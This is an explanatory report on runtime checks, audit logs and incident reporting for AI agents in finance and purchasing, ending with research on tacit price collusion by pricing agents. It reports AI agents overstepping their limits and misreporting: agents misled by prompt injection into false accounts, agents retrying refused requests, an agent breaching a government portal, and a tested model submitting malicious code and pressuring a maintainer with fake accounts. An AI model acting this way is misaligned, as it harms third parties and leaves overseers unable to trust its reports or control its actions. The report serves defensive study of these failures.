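| Deny | The action does not go ahead | The supplier is not on the approved list | None |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person's decision | The supplier changed its bank details yesterday | In the loop |
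| Observe | The action goes ahead with a flag for monitoring | This is the first order from an approved supplier | On the loop if someone is watching, otherwise out of it |
| Auto-execute | The action goes ahead | A routine order within every limit | Out of the loop |

Under "observe", the money still leaves the account, so this option suits an order that the company can cancel the next day much better than a transfer that nobody can recover. SAFR's engine accounts for this difference through five factors: reversibility, the amount of money, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and how new or unusual the action is. The last factor depends on a record of the agent's normal behaviour, which a bank that has just switched the agent on does not have.

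The fourth component is an audit log that is append-only, meaning the system can add entries but not change old ones, and tamper-evident, meaning an inspector can detect later changes. One common method stores in each entry a code calculated from the previous one, so an altered entry no longer matches the code stored after it. SAFR's log keeps the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reasons for it, and the time each stage took. The white paper calls for this record to be "independent of any party with an interest in how events are characterised". A bank that runs its own log has such an interest if a customer disputes a payment, so an outside party may need to keep the log to meet that standard.

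A more basic weakness is that the agent writes much of the envelope itself. The white paper accepts that a sophisticated prompt injection could produce a false but internally consistent account. If a hostile quotation made the purchasing agent falsely report that it had compared three suppliers, the envelope would look complete. Boksic recommends checking the envelope against a separate record of the agent's requests to other systems. This advice favours his employer's product, but the check would expose the two comparisons that never took place.

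A bank can install the check in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. The agent can produce an envelope before each action, which is called native integration, or separate software called a gateway can intercept the agent's outgoing requests. A gateway is harder for a misbehaving agent to skip and can work with agents the bank already has, but an intercepted request may contain a payee and an amount but no reasons for the payment. Neither method works if the agent has another route, such as a browser already logged in to the supplier's website.

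### What the trials measured

The case studies involve Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC with Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) lists payments, treasury work, wealth management, compliance reviews and client services among the areas where companies tested SAFR.

In its announcement of the paper, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), MAS said that agents working within set mandates bring greater efficiency and consistency, but it gave no figures for harmful actions blocked, false alarms or delays. A bank would need those figures to decide whether the check works. The case studies are better evidence that companies can fit SAFR into different kinds of work than that the check is effective.

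Two of the three uses in the announcement also carry fairly little risk of an agent acting wrongly on its own, because the agents only review documents and write assessments, or draft material that employees use with clients. The third use, payments and treasury work, is a harder test because the agents execute transactions. MAS's planned pilots and sandbox could produce the missing figures.

### The check as a function

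A company can write a runtime check as a function with three inputs and one output:

*check(a, M, H)* → deny, escalate, observe or auto-execute

Here *a* is the proposed action, *M* is the mandate and *H* is the record of past actions. For the battery buyer, *a* includes the supplier, the item, the quantity *q* and the unit price *p*. From *H*, the software calculates *N*, the number of batteries already ordered under the mandate, and *C*, their total cost. One simple version works through these rules and stops at the first that applies:

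1. Deny if the mandate has expired, if the supplier or item is not on the approved list, or if *p* > £40.
2. Deny if *N* + *q* > 500 or *C* + *pq* > £20,000.
3. Escalate if the supplier has changed its bank details in the past 30 days.
4. Observe if the company has never ordered from this supplier.
5. Otherwise, auto-execute.

Suppose the agent orders 480 batteries at £39 each from a regular supplier, for a total of £18,720. None of the rules before the last one applies, and the order goes through. That afternoon, the agent proposes buying another 200 at £38 each.

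| | First order | Second order alone | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries | 480 | 200 | 680 |
| Highest unit price | £39 | £38 | £39 |
| Total cost | £18,720 | £7,600 | £26,320 |
| Within the mandate? | Yes | Yes | No |

The second order is smaller and cheaper than the first, and a check that used only *a* and *M* would approve it. With *H*, the software adds the two orders and denies the second, because only 20 batteries and £1,280 remain.

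Someone also has to decide when an order enters *H*. If the company counts an order only after paying for it, and the supplier gives 30 days' credit, *C* will stay at zero for a month. Counting each order as soon as the check allows it is safer, but the software must then subtract any orders the supplier rejects.

A correct rule can still fail because of timing. If two copies of the agent each propose one of the orders at the same moment, both checks may find the record empty and allow the orders. The usual remedy is to reserve the batteries and the money as part of the check, so that the second check has to wait for the first.

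The second rule could escalate an order to a manager instead of denying it, so the manager could approve extra batteries for an urgent job. The approval should cover only that order. If the software treated it as a new limit, one exception for 680 batteries would permanently raise the mandate.

### Automated trading and the Knight Capital loss

Stock markets have relied on similar checks for more than a decade. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give their customers access to one. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to stop orders that would exceed set credit or capital limits, have an abnormal price or size, or look like duplicates. The credit and capital limits apply to combined exposure, so the broker has to keep a running total. The broker must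 generally control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589 requires similar checks from investment firms that use trading algorithms in the European Union. Firms must limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. Once an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must also be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. If a firm wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, risk staff must verify it and a designated person must authorise it, much as in an escalation under SAFR.

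The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012, when the market access rule already applied to it. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On 1 August, orders sent to that server activated an old function that Knight no longer used. Years earlier, Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares, so the old function kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

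Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it had not connected that limit to the software that sent orders. It also had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. Automatic emails mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Employees then made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Knight paid a $12 million penalty. Both SAFR and the market access rule call for a check before execution, and Knight's loss shows that a limit achieves little unless the software checks it before acting.

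Limits work in trading because the market provides conditions that many agents lack.

| Condition | Automated trading | Battery purchasing agent | Office agent with email and a browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard description of the action | Every order states a security and a quantity, and usually a price | Possible if suppliers accept structured orders | Often free text or clicks on a website |
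| Reference price | Market prices, usually updated continuously | Recent quotations | Often none |
| One place to check | The broker's system | The purchasing system, if the company closes other routes | Several programs and websites |
| A total to limit | Shares and money | Batteries and money | No common unit for an email, a booking and a deleted file |
| A way to stop or undo | Exchanges can halt trading and cancel some clear errors | Depends on the supplier's terms | Depends on the action |

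The battery buyer can reproduce most of these conditions by making its agent use structured orders and pay through a single account. The office agent would lose much of its usefulness if it worked that way. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said in June that some areas would still need detailed rules while in others "traditional rule-making simply won't work anymore", PYMNTS reports. He was speaking about AI in general, but limits on orders and payments seem to be among the areas that still need detailed rules.

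Even in trading, these limits don't catch every kind of misconduct. In spoofing, a trader places orders only to move the price and cancels them before anyone accepts. Each order can be within the limits, so firms and exchanges look for spoofing in patterns of orders.

### Conditions that need interpretation

Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, asked in November why anyone would give an AI agent looser limits than an experienced portfolio manager (Tan 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). Some of a manager's limits are easy to apply to an agent. If a manager may put no more than 5 per cent of a client's money into one company, a program can enforce the same cap on an agent.

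A manager may also have to choose investments that are suitable for the client. A program can confirm that a fund's risk rating of 4 is within the client's limit of 5, but those numbers don't show that the client told an adviser last week that they need the money for a house in March. The company could add a field for planned withdrawals, which would help in this case but not with a client who has just lost a job.

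"Approved purpose" is similarly hard to check in purchasing. The software could require every order to have a purpose code from a list. But if the agent fills in the code, it can label almost anything "production supplies", and the check will confirm only that the code is on the list. Having a production manager create the code is better, but the manager then has to be involved before each new kind of purchase.

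A company could use a second AI model to check whether an order suits its stated purpose. The second model can read the forecast and the client's letters, which a simple rule can't take into account. But it may make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if both receive the same misleading quotation. Because its answer is an estimate, the company still has to choose how high a score lets the order through. Applying legal terms such as "reasonable" also requires choosing a threshold.

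### Harm spread over several permitted actions

A running total works when the harm consists of too much of one thing, but other harmful sequences have no quantity to total. For example, an agent might be allowed to update suppliers' bank details and to pay approved suppliers' invoices. If a fraudster's email leads it to change a supplier's account number, the next payment to that supplier will go to the fraudster, even though both actions are permitted and the amount is correct.

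The battery buyer could catch this with the escalation rule for recent changes to bank details, if somebody had thought of the sequence beforehand. An agent with 50 types of action has 2,450 ordered pairs of different types and 117,600 ordered triples. Most are harmless, and no company will write a rule for each. A company can reduce the number by giving the bank-details tool and the payment tool to different agents, but one agent might still act on information the other has changed.

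Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap", in which failures arise as an agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions. For example, an agent may miss how two sub-tasks are related or cut corners to finish. A runtime check is applied to the proposed action at the end of this process, so it may allow every step of a plan that was wrong from the start.

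Some changes appear only over a longer period. Loring (2026), of the law firm Jones Walker, says that agents can gradually start to pursue their objectives through unintended means without visibly failing. For example, a purchasing agent might give one supplier 30 per cent of its orders in January and 90 per cent by June. Each order could be reasonable, yet the factory would come to depend on a single firm. Loring recommends tracking patterns over time. A check can help with this if *H* goes back far enough and someone has decided which patterns matter.

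### Out-of-date information

The check depends on information from other systems. If the stock database updates overnight, a delivery that arrives at 9 a.m. won't appear until the next day. A rule that allows orders only when stock is below 100 could then let the agent reorder batteries that the factory received that morning. Live data costs more and may slow the check, so the company might require it only for large orders.

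A check can become out of date while an escalated action waits for approval. Suppose an order passes every limit at 10 a.m. but goes to a manager because the supplier's bank details are new. By the time the manager approves it at 4 p.m., another agent may have spent the remaining budget. The software should therefore run the check again after approval. It should also confirm that the order hasn't changed, because otherwise the manager could approve an order for 200 batteries and the agent could send one for 400.

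The check still has to return a decision when the stock database or the list of cancelled mandates is unavailable. Denying every order could stop a factory, but allowing them all would remove the protection when the company has the least information. A reasonable compromise would let small, reversible orders through as "observe" and escalate the rest. A fraudster who could make the database fail might then send many small orders, so the running total has to work even when other data is missing.

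### False alarms and missed cases

Many checks estimate how likely an action is to be harmful, and the company must choose how high that likelihood has to be before the action is stopped. Harmful actions are usually rare, so even an accurate check can flag far more harmless actions than harmful ones.

Suppose a bank's agents propose 100,000 payments a day and 100 of them are harmful. A check that detects 95 per cent of harmful payments and wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless ones finds 95 of the 100. It also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless payments, so only 4.5 per cent of the 2,093 flagged payments are harmful. The table compares this setting with a stricter and a looser one. The rates are invented, and each review is assumed to take three minutes.

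| Setting | Harmful payments detected | False alarms | Share of flags that are harmful | Harmful payments missed | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: detects 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 99 | 9,990 | 1% | 1 | 504 |
| Middle: detects 95%, wrongly flags 2% | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% | 5 | 105 |
| Loose: detects 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 60 | 100 | 37.5% | 40 | 8 |

The best setting depends on the cost of a missed harmful payment. If each review costs £2 and each missed harmful payment costs £500, the strict setting costs £20,678 a day, the middle one £6,686 and the loose one about £20,320. If a missed harmful payment costs £5,000, the strict setting becomes the cheapest, at £25,178 a day compared with £29,186 for the middle one. A bank therefore has good reason to use a stricter setting for larger payments, which fits SAFR's use of the amount of money as a factor. These figures assume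 that reviewers recognise every harmful payment they see, but tired reviewers will miss some.

Fixed limits make it clear whether a payment broke the rule, but there is still a trade-off between stopping fraudulent payments and allowing sensible ones. A £20,000 limit blocks a sensible order for £20,100 and allows a fraudulent one for £19,900. Lowering the limit to £10,000 would block more fraudulent orders, but also more sensible ones.

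Agents can also try again after a refusal. If a check missed 5 per cent of harmful requests and the attempts were independent, an agent that submitted 20 versions of a harmful request would have about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a rewritten request may fail for the same reason as the original. But a detailed explanation of each refusal could help the agent find wording that passes. The battery buyer could borrow from the EU's trading rules and suspend the agent after three refusals, until an employee has looked at what it was trying to buy.

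## Keeping records, monitoring and reporting incidents

A runtime check will sometimes let a harmful order through. The company then has to find out what its agent did and whether the same thing has happened before. Logging rules require the company to keep the evidence, monitoring rules require someone to review it, and incident-reporting rules determine whether the company must tell anyone outside. Few of these rules currently bind a company that runs an ordinary purchasing agent.

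### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and show the deployer how it operates. For remote biometric identification, the Act lists minimum contents: when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. It gives no such list for other high-risk systems, so the provider of a recruitment agent has to decide which of the agent's many steps the log must cover.

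Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise. An employer that rents a recruitment agent may control few of them, because it might receive only the final ranking while the provider or a cloud company holds the record of how the agent produced it. An applicant who complains after eight months may find that everyone who held the log has lawfully deleted it.

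Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform after release. Where relevant, they must also analyse how these systems interact with other AI systems, which few other statutory provisions anywhere mention. But a provider can only analyse the data it receives, and the firm operating the other system has no duty under Article 72 to supply any.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The report is due once the provider has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for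 a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

All of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect on recruitment and consumer credit before December 2027. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models already have a separate duty to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets deadlines for these reports, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission admitted that OpenAI had filed no report on the RubyGems incident, which suggests that the duty does not yet work reliably.

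### What British data protection law requires

The DRCF stated in March that ICO rules "require traceable logs", but that phrase does not appear in the UK GDPR. The UK GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply, and most larger ones must keep a general description of the personal data they use, the purposes and the recipients. That description would not show what an agent did at a particular time. The Data Protection Act 2018 expressly requires logs of who consulted or disclosed data, but only from police forces and other law enforcement bodies.

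Other organisations will probably need traceable logs as evidence. An employer that cannot show which data its agent used, for example, will struggle to answer an applicant who contests the decision. The duty to report breaches is much more precise. If an agent emails a customer file to the wrong supplier, the company must normally tell the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk.

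The ICO addressed agents directly on 8 October. It contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards, according to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026). On the same day it announced that ten developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. Those commitments mainly concern training data and people's rights over it, so they don't settle the questions about agents. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

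The ICO also opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November. Nothing in the 37-page document is binding, but the answers will inform the ICO's statutory code on AI and automated decisions (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The document contains 30 requests for evidence (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). Several concern records: how firms log an agent's identity alongside its actions, how they make tampering evident, how logs support decisions made in several stages, and how a summary after each task could show users what the agent did and with whose data.

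The ICO's requests for companies to say what their logs contain suggest that it may not yet have a standard for traceable logs, so the meaning of the DRCF's phrase seems less settled than it sounds.

### Continuous monitoring and agent inventories

Singapore's framework recommends more than British law requires, but it is voluntary. IMDA describes a log that covers an agent's actions, decisions and interactions across all its components. It advises companies to release agents gradually and monitor them continuously, because nobody can anticipate every risk. It also recommends managing changes carefully, since a small change can have a disproportionately large effect. The battery buyer might first let its agent buy stationery, allow it to buy batteries after a month without errors, and return to close monitoring whenever the developer updates the model.

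The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, has given banks similar advice. Its June consultation report offers a "menu" of 12 sound practices for adopting AI. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) groups them under governance, management of AI over its lifecycle, and cyber and related risks. The law firm Skadden expects the practices to influence supervisors, although they are not an international standard. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) advises financial institutions to keep a central inventory of their AI.

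*Response to Consultation*, by Stephen T, describes an FSB case study of an inventory that records each agent's tools, components and technical guardrails, and in which each agent is certified for use within defined boundaries. Stephen T, who has worked on financial crime for two decades, would add a named owner, whether the agent can move money and how far it can delegate to other agents. A bank that finds a strange payment needs both the inventory and a log of what its agents did, because a log entry from an unlisted agent doesn't lead to anyone who can explain it.

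People cannot watch all this activity. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the FSB accepts this and recommends using AI to monitor other AI, alongside human oversight. Stephen T warns that a monitor built on the same model as the agent may fail in the same way. A simple program that compares orders with deliveries would be less capable but wouldn't share that weakness.

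The table sets out how much of this was binding in early December 2026.

| Source | Who must act | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Keep logs for at least six months, monitor, report serious incidents | In practice, from December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model providers | Track and report serious incidents | Binding |
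| UK GDPR | Organisations that control personal data | Demonstrate compliance; report risky breaches within 72 hours | Binding |
| ICO call for evidence | Nobody | None; asks how firms keep logs | Closed on 20 November |
| IMDA framework | Deployers | Log and monitor continuously | Voluntary |
| FSB sound practices | Financial institutions | Keep inventories and activity records | Consultation report |

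None of the binding rules specifically requires the battery buyer to log its agent's negotiations. British tax law makes the company keep the invoice, generally for six years, but an invoice does not show how the agent arrived at the price.

### A log entry for the battery order

Suppose the purchasing agent orders 500 batteries at £39.50. A useful log entry would let somebody who was not there work out who authorised the order, what the agent knew and what happened.

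| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 10:14:07 UTC |
| Agent | Purchasing agent 1, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| Principal and owner | The battery buyer; its procurement manager |
| Mandate | Number 207: up to 500 batteries, £40 each, £20,000 in total |
| Information used | The supplier's quotation and the stock record from 10:12 |
| Action requested | Order 500 batteries at £39.50, reference B-1 |
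| Check | Within every limit; auto-execute |
| Human approval | None required |
| Result | Order sent; reply awaited |
| Agent's stated reason | Stock will run out in nine days |
| Link | A code calculated from the previous entry |

The version numbers are easy to leave out. If the developer updated the model on 2 December and orders became erratic on 3 December, a log that recorded only "purchasing agent 1" would omit the most likely cause. The log should also include the actual quotation the agent used, or a reference to a stored copy, because the supplier may later change the original page.

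The stated reason is the least reliable field, because the model wrote it, so an investigator should compare it with the stock record.

Stephen T proposes five properties for records of important actions. The records should identify the agent and its principal, reveal tampering and carry synchronised timestamps. Someone other than the agent's supplier should be able to verify them, and the parties to a transaction should keep them in a form that lets them reconcile their records with each other. The entry above, like SAFR's log, largely meets the first two. Reconciling records is harder because it needs the other firm's cooperation.

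### One disputed order in two logs

The supplier delivers 500 batteries on Friday and another 500 on Monday, then invoices the buyer for £39,500. The buyer is sure that it ordered only once. The two firms' logs contain these entries:

| Time | Buyer's log | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:07 | Sends an order for 500 | |
| 10:14:09 | | Receives an order for 500 and accepts it |
| 10:14:12 | | Sends the first acceptance |
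| 10:14:40 | No reply; sends the order again | |
| 10:14:41 | | Receives an order for 500 and accepts it |
| 10:14:42 | | Sends the second acceptance |
| 10:14:43 | Receives one acceptance | |

The buyer's log shows one order, a repeat of that order and a single acceptance. The buyer's runtime check counted the repeat as the same purchase, so the spending total never went above £19,750. The supplier's log shows two valid orders. Both logs are accurate, and an auditor who saw only one would probably side with the firm that kept it.

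The buyer cannot tell from its own log that the supplier accepted the first message, and the supplier cannot tell from its own that the second message was a repeat. Only the combined logs show that an acceptance went missing, but they don't show where. It may have been lost in a messaging service that belongs to neither firm.

Even small clock errors make this worse. If the supplier's clock ran 40 seconds slow, its log would show both orders arriving before the buyer had sent anything, the first at 10:13:29 and the second at 10:14:01.

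A shared reference would have prevented most of the trouble. If the buyer's agent had put "B-1" in both messages and the supplier's software had checked for repeated references, the software would have answered the second message with a copy of the first acceptance. The supplier could also have added up the orders under mandate 207 and refused to go beyond 500. Signatures would prove that the buyer sent both messages, but not that it received the first acceptance. To prove that, the buyer's agent would have to return a signed receipt.

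### Transparency agents

The DRCF suggests that mapping systems, and potentially "transparency agents", could help establish who is responsible when several agents interact, but it does not set out a technical design. In the battery dispute, a transparency agent could sit between the two firms and record each message as it passed. The record would show that the two orders were identical and whether the first acceptance ever left the supplier.

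The recorder could store a code calculated from each message, along with the time, instead of the message itself. If the firms later disagreed about the wording, either could produce its copy, and anyone could check whether it matched the code. This would keep their prices private, although the record would still show who trades with whom and how often.

Somebody also has to run the recorder. The buyer might not trust one that belongs to the supplier's software company, and an independent one would cost money and could fail. A recorder that served a whole industry and stored full messages would hold prices that competitors are not supposed to share. A simple recording program would be safer than a language model, which might summarise a message wrongly. A recorder between the firms would not capture what happened inside them, so the buyer would still need its own log to show that it meant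 the second message as a repeat.

### The Medicare breach

Logs and monitoring help outsiders only if somebody tells them what the records show. A breach of an Australian government portal shows how long that can take. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates, which come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
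|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, enters a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
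| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

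No Australian rule specifically required an AI developer to report such an incident. Australia's data breach law requires the organisation that holds the personal information to report a breach, but that organisation didn't know about the incident for 84 days. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff opened it about 36 hours later.

A reporting deadline would have fixed only part of this delay. Deadlines usually run from the moment a company becomes aware of an incident. With a five-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report by about 17 August, about three and a half weeks earlier than it did. The 54 days before that were due to a failure of monitoring. A reporting rule could discourage companies from monitoring, because a company that never reviews its logs may not learn of incidents it would have to report. The government was responsible for the last nine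 days of delay, so any rule also needs to name a recipient who will read the report and pass it on.

On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. One recommendation says the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, presented mandatory reporting as already decided. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), but it does not expect to introduce legislation until 2027.

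Until then, disclosure depends largely on the developer. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site in an earlier incident, which the company confirmed only after Reuters wrote about it. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting cyberattacks by "escaped AI agents" (MLex, *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks*, 2026).

### The AI Security Institute's test

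The second incident happened in July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents, so the institute and Anthropic were under no such duty to disclose the episode. It might not have counted as a serious incident under the AI Act either, because the Act's definition requires an incident to lead to harm, and a maintainer may reject malicious code before anyone uses it. The Medicare breach might also fall outside the definition, since OpenAI found no sign that its agent had reached patient records. EU aviation law is broader and also requires reports of events that could have endangered an aircraft. A similar rule for agents would have covered both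 incidents, but someone would have to decide which of an agent's many failed or blocked actions counted as near misses.

The maintainer also had the most urgent need to know, because they could reject the code and warn the project's users. Reports under Article 73 go to authorities, so a law that copied it would require a report to a regulator in a case like this, but not to the maintainer whose project the model had attacked.

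### Cost, privacy and commercial secrecy

Storing detailed logs costs less than searching them for a harmful action. Suppose the company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day keeps everything the model reads and writes. If each action takes 20 calls to the model at 400 kilobytes each, the log grows by 80 gigabytes a day and reaches about 14.6 terabytes after six months. At 2 US cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much costs around $300 a month.

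The company could keep a short entry for every action and delete the full text after 30 days, which would save money and reduce the privacy risk. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach, and a company with the same delay would have deleted the details before it knew it needed them. Keeping the full text longer for payments and for actions on outside systems would be a better compromise.

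Privacy is a stronger objection to complete logging than cost is. An agent that handles a customer's insurance claim may read medical letters, and a complete log would hold a second copy that thieves could steal and more employees could read. Data protection law requires organisations to use only the data they need. It also gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have their data erased, which is hard to do in a log designed so that nobody can change it. A company can store the letters separately and put only a reference in the log. It can then delete a letter while keeping the record that the agent read it.

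The battery buyer also has commercial reasons to keep its log private, because the log contains its £40 ceiling and quotations from other suppliers. The supplier's log may contain the lowest price its agent could accept. Either firm would be foolish to hand over its whole log to settle an argument about a repeated message. They could agree in advance to exchange only the messages that passed between them, and to have an independent expert read the rest if the dispute required it. The law on liability and evidence would determine whether a court could demand more.

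Many companies would rather monitor outcomes than every step. The battery buyer could compare orders with deliveries and prices with the market, and investigate only when something looked wrong. This costs less and collects less personal data. It also suits regulators such as the FCA, which expects financial firms to show that they deliver good outcomes for customers. Monitoring outcomes may well be enough for routine purchases.

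Outcome monitoring works less well when the agent harms a third party. OpenAI's agent was researching medical spending, and a manager who judged it by its report might have seen nothing wrong, because the damage was to an Australian government portal. A record of which outside systems the agent contacted and what it did there would have pointed to the breach, and would be far smaller than a log of every step. OpenAI could also have checked that record on 19 June.

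## Harms that arise between agents

Customers can lose money because of how agents respond to each other, even when every firm's logs show that no agent broke a rule. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts such failures into miscoordination (agents with compatible goals get in each other's way), conflict (agents with opposed goals leave people worse off), and collusion (agents cooperate at somebody else's expense). Errors can also spread from agent to agent, and many agents can cause harm by making the same sensible move at the same time. Of these problems, competition authorities have studied collusion over prices the longest.

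### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Suppose two online sellers offer the same phone charger, which costs each of them £8. Customers buy 100 a week from whichever seller is cheaper, or 50 from each if the prices are equal. Each seller has an agent that sets its price once a week. If both charge £12, each makes £4 per charger on 50 chargers and earns £200 a week. If one agent cuts its price to £11, its seller gets all 100 sales and earns £300 that week. The other agent matches the cut a week later, and from then on each seller earns £150 a week.

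| Week | Total earned by staying at £12 | Total earned by cutting to £11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £200 | £300 |
| 2 | £400 | £450 |
| 3 | £600 | £600 |
| 4 | £800 | £750 |
| 5 | £1,000 | £900 |

The seller that cuts its price is behind from the fourth week. If both agents are instructed to maximise long-run profit and each expects the other to match any cut, both therefore have good reason to stay at £12. Customers keep paying £400 a week more than the chargers cost, although the agents have exchanged no messages and made no agreement. A runtime check that allowed any price from £8 to £15 would pass every price they set.

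The result depends on how quickly a rival responds and how many sellers there are. If the second agent took two weeks to match the cut, the first would earn £300 twice and would not fall behind until the seventh week. If software checks rivals' prices every minute, a price cut wins almost no extra sales. With four sellers, each earns only £100 at £12, and one that cuts its price stays ahead or level until the tenth week.

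This problem also arises only when rivals can see the price. The battery supplier negotiated £39.50 in private, so another supplier's agent could not have matched it. Shops that post prices online are much more exposed to it than firms that bargain over each order.

### Experiments with pricing agents

The charger example assumes that each agent expects the other to match a price cut. Calvano and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn to price this way. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps updating its estimate of how much each one earns in the long run. Two programs competed in a simulated market, without instructions to cooperate. On average, they earned about 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made over ordinary competition. When the researchers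 forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

Learning to collude took hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a day, 365,000 rounds would take 1,000 years. A company could train its pricing program in a simulation first, but competitors could easily exploit the program once it was in use. For these reasons, many economists doubted that such collusion would arise in practice.

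A language model needs no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put agents based on GPT-4 into nearly the same simulated market. In its simplest form, each unit costs 1 to make, and firm 1 sells

*q₁* = 100 × *A₁* / (*A₁* + *A₂* + 1), where *A* = exp((2 − *p*) / 0.25)

*p* is a firm's price and *A* measures how attractive its product is at that price. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm. Unlike in the charger example, a small price cut wins only some of the rival's customers. The formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47, at which neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92, which would raise each firm's profit from about 22 to 34 a round and reduce total sales from about 94 units to 73.

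Each run lasted 300 rounds. Before setting a price, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, along with plans it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise the user's long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also software. The agents could not message each other.

The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first set repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The second mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the first led to substantially higher prices, with total profits close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about competition law.

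To find out why, the researchers examined 88,419 sentences from the agents' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, though 221 of those were about avoiding one. This alone is weak evidence, since a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its behaviour, so the researchers rewound the simulations to an early round and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices, which is much stronger evidence that trying to avoid a price war was part of the cause. In the pricing data, agents also responded to a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds.

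An August 2026 revision of the study reports that the results still hold with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and when the two firms use different kinds of pricing agent. But the study's main market has only two firms, which always see each other's prices, and no new competitor can enter. Real markets often have more sellers, and some have large buyers who can demand a discount. A 2026 paper by Keppo and colleagues, cited by the CMA, found that more agents, and more varied ones, can reduce the risk of collusion.

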